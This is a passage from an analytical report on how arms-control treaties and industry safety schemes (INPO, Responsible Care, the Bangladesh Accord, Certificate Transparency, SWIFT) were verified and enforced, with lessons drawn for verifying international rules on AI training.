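| Syria, from 2013 | Partly | Military sites during a civil war | Declared stock destroyed, other weapons hidden |

The two rounds of INF talks are the best evidence for the theory because they involved the same countries and weapons. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms themselves. In the second round they proposed watching one missile factory, with a sensor that would detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the risk acceptable. Other things had also changed, including the Soviet leader, so the new procedures may not be the only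 reason the second round succeeded.

Iraq's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. That service guarded Saddam and had also concealed the weapons programmes, so inspecting it properly would have revealed how to get past his guards. Saddam had reason to fear this, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

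Coe and Vaynman argue that, without this danger, Iraq could have opened everything to inspectors and avoided the 2003 war. That may go too far, because a US government determined to remove Saddam might have rejected even a perfect inspection report, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Biological weapons fit the theory less well. Monitoring from outside was poor and inspections would have been intrusive, so the theory predicts no agreement, yet most of the world signed one. The convention can still support the theory if we count only agreements that stop the weapons, since the Soviet Union kept making them. Later talks on adding inspections fit the theory better. They collapsed in 2001 when the United States objected that the proposed visits would expose biodefence work and trade secrets without catching cheats.

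Syria is weak evidence either way. Assad may have kept inspectors out because he feared what they would learn about his army, but he also had bombs to hide, which is enough to explain the refusal.

The theory leaves out other influences on agreements. Baker's review of nuclear negotiations finds that governments also worried about cost, disruption to industry, national sovereignty and the need to pass new laws. Vaynman has since argued that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

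Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem by telling each side only whether the other had complied. Proposals for a shared AI auditor are similar. But both sides have to trust that nobody has infiltrated the inspector, and what happened in Iraq gives governments a reason to doubt that.

### Why the record looks better than it should

Baker reports that the strongest widely used verification systems for nuclear weapons have had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but Coe and Vaynman argue that governments mostly sign treaties where checking is feasible. If they are right, existing treaties are a poor guide to the ones that governments could not agree on.

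Suppose that five of 20 possible agreements are easy to check and would succeed 90% of the time, while the other 15 are hard to check and would succeed 30% of the time. If governments sign only the five, historians will see a success rate of 90%, although the average for all 20 is 45%. A proposed agreement on AI could belong to either group, so we cannot use the historical record to estimate its chance of success until we know how easy it would be to check.

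Verification systems have also had few real tests. According to Baker, the strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them. If there were three attempts, a system that catches only 37% of violations would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Other violations may have succeeded and remained unknown. But a system that deters cheating faces few attempts, so their rarity is partly a good sign.

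### How far does the likeness to AI go?

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with the right preparation, most of the problems would be ones governments have already managed with nuclear weapons. In both cases, inspectors must check private companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and deal with equipment that has peaceful uses. Inspectors can also keep accounts of chips much as the IAEA does of uranium, and far fewer companies make advanced chips than handle nuclear material. Baker did most of this research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team.

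Governments have also let inspectors near secrets without revealing them. Under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, soldiers opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The IAEA said in 1998 that it knew of no substantiated leak of its inspection data since 1970.

The likeness is weaker in several ways that matter for detecting cheating:

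- **Traces.** Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can find later. They found some at three suspected sites in Iran. Training an AI model leaves nothing comparable.
- **Copies.** A missile that inspectors have watched someone destroy is gone, but a developer could delete a banned model in front of them and keep a copy. Syria needed buildings to hide its bombs, while a model fits on storage drives that one person can carry.
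- **Software.** Inspectors of nuclear sites mostly count, measure and take samples. To check AI rules they may also need some access to code or models, and nuclear inspections offer no obvious precedent for that.
- **Speed.** Large warships took years to build, so rivals had time to notice and respond. A developer can finish a training run in months. In the example above where the weapons were worth 60, raising the chance of success per period from 10% to 30% raises the required detection from 17% to 79%.

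The secrecy problem could be milder or worse for AI than it was for weapons. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites in open societies, which describes many American data centres better than Chinese ones. But the same chips may also serve an army or hold customers' private data. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a wider dilemma in which governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones.

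Nuclear negotiators also knew what the bomb could do. When Baker wrote in 2023, some of the dangers of AI were more speculative, and governments gave them fairly low priority. That difference has since narrowed, with the attack on Hugging Face and the talks between the United States and China.

Baker's main practical advice is to start with a limited system and make it easy to expand. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities, and started looking for secret ones only after Iraq's covert nuclear program came to light. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

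Changes that the IAEA could adopt by majority vote, such as new inspection equipment, came years sooner than those that each country had to ratify. An AI agreement could therefore let a majority of its members extend inspections when a gap appears. But a majority might also use that power to weaken inspections, a risk that worried the people who negotiated the nuclear safeguards.

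## Which industry safety schemes worked, and why did others fail?

Rival companies have also made joint safety promises, usually after a disaster at one of them damaged the whole industry. Some let outsiders inspect them and faced ruin if they failed, while others assessed their own compliance.

### Nuclear power: INPO

After the partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, the companies that ran America's reactors feared that another accident anywhere could shut down every reactor. A panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that the companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months.

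About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant that includes experienced operators from other companies. These peers watch the staff at work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives learn them at a private annual meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing. Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it prevents the public from judging whether INPO is too lenient.

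INPO's members have financial reasons to take its ratings seriously. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all US reactors share the cost of a very large accident at any one of them. The industry's own insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the government regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

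INPO can also call on the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has also put pressure directly on managers. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's top managers to the owner's board, and the chairman and president soon left.

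American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and now produce more than 90%. This mainly measures reliability, though a plant that rarely breaks down is probably safer too. INPO's contribution to the improvement is hard to isolate because every operator joined and the NRC also became stricter after the accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the operators, the NRC and INPO together.

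INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety scheme that all its members had to adopt.

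Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning a factory or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. Once a year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

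King and Lenox tested whether members had cleaned up faster than other companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Their method had four steps:

1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest.
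2. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release (α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size², with size measured in employees).
3. They subtracted this from what the plant actually released, and put the differences on a common scale. A plant that was dirtier than expected got a positive score.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

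Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. But that test can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the study, and most members had belonged from the start. So the study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made members improve faster, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

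The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members of Responsible Care improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. If the association had reported only the industry total, the scheme would have looked like a great success.

Other differences between the companies could explain part of the result. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier, or may already have made the cheap improvements. The study also did not measure accidents. Still, the result fits what *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls adverse selection. Poor performers have the most to gain from joining a scheme that cannot keep them out, because membership makes them look like everyone else.

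By 2002 the association had tightened the programme by replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. Outside checks may have helped, but other parts of the programme changed too.

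He also found that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public concern. Barnett and King found that it reduced the harm that one member's problems did to the rest of the industry. So the scheme protected the industry's reputation, which was one of its aims, but a reputation can improve without the plants becoming safer.

### Clothing: from buyers' audits to the Bangladesh Accord

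On 23 April 2013, workers noticed deep cracks in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five clothing factories. An engineer declared it unsafe, but managers ordered the workers back the next morning. The building collapsed, killing 1,134 people.

Two of the factories had been through the audit scheme of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a group of mainly European buyers, according to *Oversight and accountability in the social auditing industry*. TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality controls, audited one of the two factories for a member of the group a few months before the collapse. *More for show than safety*, by ECCHR, a legal group that filed complaints about the audit, says the audit report missed child labour and described the building's construction quality as good. TÜV replied that the audit system did not cover fire and building safety,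 according to Human Rights Watch (2018). If so, even a perfect audit could have omitted the cracks, and a buyer who read a favourable report might not have known that building safety was outside its scope.

Three weeks after the collapse, clothing brands and two international union federations began signing the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). More than 200 brands eventually joined. The factory owners who had to make the repairs did not sign, so the brands promised to use their buying power:

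- They would require their suppliers to accept inspections and make repairs by set dates, and stop buying from any that refused.
- They would agree prices that made the repairs affordable, or help in other ways, such as with loans.
- They would pay for the inspections, with each brand contributing according to its share of production, up to $500,000 a year.

A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair appointed the chief inspector, who could not work for a brand, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports. The inspector had to publish each report, along with any repair plan, within six weeks of the inspection. Brands and unions could take disputes to binding arbitration and enforce the decision in court. These rules removed much of the conflict of interest that distorted audits in Gujarat.

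By January 2018, inspectors had visited over 1,800 factories and found more than 118,500 hazards, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Factories had fixed 83% of the hazards found in the first round. The brands' threat to stop buying was real, since in June 2024 the agreement's successor, the International Accord (2025), listed 240 factories that its signatories could not buy from, about 9% of all those inspected.

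The unions also took two brands to arbitration in 2016, arguing that they had not made their suppliers fix hazards in time or ensured that the factories could afford the work. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). Both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, less than many sprinkler systems cost, but the case had an effect before it ended. IndustriALL, one of the unions, says one of the brand's suppliers went from completing about 50% of its repairs to more than 90% in the year after the claim. The settlements kept the brands' names secret, and the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken the agreement.

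#### The critics' case

Factory owners complained that they paid for safer buildings while the brands kept bargaining for lower prices, according to The Daily Star's *Accord* (2018). The agreement allowed this because it required brands to make repairs "financially feasible" without defining how much they should pay. Prentice and Wickramasingha (2025), in *Just transition in Bangladesh's readymade garment industry*, agree that the funding duties were unclear. They add that leaving factory owners and the government off the committee weakened support for the agreement in Bangladesh.

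Workers may also have borne some of the cost through lower wages. In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) studied the whole response to the collapse, including a higher minimum wage. By 2016, conditions had improved but women's wages had fallen by 20%, according to Evidensia's summary of the paper. The researchers think employers cut pay to cover the cost of better conditions. They could not separate the Accord's effect from the effects of the other changes.

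The Accord also left out many of the riskiest workplaces. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) found that the Accord and a similar American-led scheme together covered about 2,300 active factories but not their subcontractors, of which there were perhaps 3,000. Even in covered factories, some dangers went uninspected. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, an Accord factory, and killed 13 people. Inspectors had not checked it because the agreement did not yet include boilers.

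In 2018, Quartz reported, a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord to stop work after a factory owner sued it. In 2020 the Accord handed its inspections to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, whose board includes factory owners. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by labour groups, argues that the owners have weakened enforcement. The council barred 24 factories in 2021 but only five in the first ten months of 2024. Fewer bans could mean that factories had become safer, but the memo also has stronger evidence from shipping records. Of the 57 factories barred under the council, 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and at least 13 of those were supplying brands that had promised not to buy from them.

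On 30 June 2026 the RMG Sustainability Council covered 1,773 factories and had verified repairs for 81% of 156,325 hazards, according to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The rate varied widely by type of hazard. At the end of March, the council had verified 92% of electrical repairs but only 54% of repairs to fire alarms and 52% to sprinklers and similar systems. Factories said that 72% of boiler hazards were fixed or ready to check, but inspectors had confirmed only 7%, partly because they had not started regular follow-up visits until June 2025.

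Repairs are much better evidence than the number of disasters. If a collapse as deadly as Rana Plaza happens about once every 20 years, there is a 51% chance of going 13 years without one even if nothing has improved (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

### Web certificates: letting everyone see

A browser that connects to a bank's website must check that it has not reached an impostor. The website shows it a certificate, a digital document that links the site's address to a key that only the site should have. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. Each browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

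Most of these authorities can issue a certificate for any web address. Google can choose a careful authority for its own sites, but an attacker who breaks into a careless one can still obtain a certificate for google.com. Web security is therefore a weakest-link good, like flood protection on Hirshleifer's island.

In the summer of 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one to spy on Google users in Iran, probably about 300,000 people. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public. The attack came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a special check for Google's own sites. Browser makers stopped trusting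 DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September. Investigators later found weak passwords, outdated software and poorly separated networks, which the audits had not prevented.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, which they published as a technical standard in 2013. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends it to several logs.
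2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without enough of these promises. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since April 2018.
4. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

Each log can only grow. It combines hashes of its entries in pairs, then pairs the results, until a single hash remains. Altering any old entry changes that hash. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion), so outsiders can check the log without trusting the company that runs it.

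In 2015 the logs showed that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec said they were for internal tests. In 2017 a researcher used the logs to find more faulty certificates, some of them issued through a Korean partner that Symantec had not supervised properly. Google's investigation grew to include at least 30,000 certificates, though Symantec disputed that number. Browser makers decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

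The process took until late 2018 because Symantec had issued nearly a third of the web's certificates, and rejecting them all at once would have broken many websites. DigiNotar was small enough for browsers to remove in days. A browser's threat to reject an authority's certificates is therefore least credible against the largest authorities, although it worked against Symantec.

Entrust lost Chrome's trust for new certificates in 2024 without any known attack. Google cited years of rule-breaking and unkept promises to improve. Entrust also sold its certificate business. Under the condition worked out earlier, a 1% chance of detection is enough to deter an authority that would gain $1 million by breaking the rules and lose a business worth $99 million if caught.

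Public logs are useful only if somebody reads them. In September 2025 Cloudflare, a company that helps run much of the web, learned that a Croatian certificate authority had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for one of Cloudflare's services, the first in February 2024. The certificates had been in the logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them.

### Banks: SWIFT's security programme

Banks send each other payment orders through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative with more than 11,000 users. In February 2016 hackers broke into the central bank of Bangladesh and used its SWIFT connection to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of that has never been recovered. The hackers did this without breaking into SWIFT's own network, because an order from a bank's hacked computer looked genuine.

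SWIFT then made its users adopt minimum security controls, such as separating their payment computers from the office network and requiring a second proof of identity at login. There were 16 mandatory controls in 2017 and 25 by 2024. At first the banks attested to their own compliance, as US defence contractors did. Since 2021 they have had to support the attestation with an independent assessment, but their own internal auditors can do it. A bank can ask to see another bank's attestation before doing business with it, and SWIFT can report non-compliant users to their regulators.

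By the first deadline, at the end of 2017, users responsible for 99% of SWIFT's traffic had submitted attestations, but submitting one did not prove that a user's controls worked. Thieves stole money through SWIFT connections in India and Chile over the following months. SWIFT reported in 2019 that the typical fraudulent order had shrunk from tens of millions of dollars to between $250,000 and $2 million. Better controls might explain this, but thieves may also have learned that small orders attract less attention. Without a public count of attempted and successful thefts before and after 2016, nobody outside SWIFT can tell how much the programme helped.

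### What the successes had in common

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Bangladesh Accord to 2020 | Web certificates | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Reactor operators | Members of the trade association | Brands and unions | Certificate authorities | Banks |
| Who had to act | Plant staff | Members' plants | Factory owners | Authorities and their partners | Banks |
| Who checked | INPO's staff and operators from other plants | Members themselves | Independent inspectors | Paid auditors, then also anyone reading the logs | Banks themselves, then internal or outside assessors |
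| Who saw the results | Members, their insurer and sometimes the NRC | The association | The public | The public | SWIFT, and other banks on request |
| What a failure cost | Embarrassment, higher premiums or a shutdown | Nothing in practice | Loss of more than 200 buyers; arbitration for brands | Loss of the business | A report to regulators, and perhaps lost business |
| What was measured | Output and breakdowns | Toxic emissions, by outside researchers | Hazards found and repaired | Certificates issued | Attestations and the size of thefts |

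INPO, the Accord in its early years and web certificates since the logs began seem to have been the most successful. In each, someone outside the company being checked could inspect its work directly, and someone the company depended on could punish it. The insurer and the NRC had that power over reactor operators, buyers had it over clothing factories, and browser makers had it over certificate authorities. Responsible Care had neither feature in the 1990s. King and Lenox similarly suggested that such schemes may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

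Publishing results seems to matter less than getting them to someone with the power to act. The Accord published its inspection reports and INPO kept its ratings secret, but both sets of results reached people who could act on them. Audits alone were not enough, since DigiNotar and a factory in Rana Plaza had both been audited.

These patterns are suggestive, but five cases chosen because they are well known cannot show what caused the successes. Suppose three of the five schemes succeeded, and we look for a feature that those three share and the other two lack. If each scheme has a 50% chance of having any given feature, whether or not it succeeded, that feature has a 1 in 32 chance of fitting this pattern by luck. If we consider 20 such features, the chance that at least one fits is 47% (1 − (31/32)²⁰).

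The industries also differed in ways unrelated to their schemes. King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care and that regulation limited competition between them, so a nuclear operator was less likely to lose customers by spending more on safety. Causation could also run the other way, with companies accepting strict checks where they already expected to pass them. All five schemes began or changed after a disaster, so safety would probably have improved somewhat without them, as frightened managers took more care and governments watched more closely.

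Only the study of Responsible Care compared members with a large group of non-members, and even those companies had chosen whether to join. The Accord could have provided better evidence if it had inspected factories in random order, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned their new rules at random, and compared accidents and repairs at inspected factories with those at factories still waiting. But after more than 1,100 deaths, it would have been hard to justify an order that might leave the most dangerous buildings until last.
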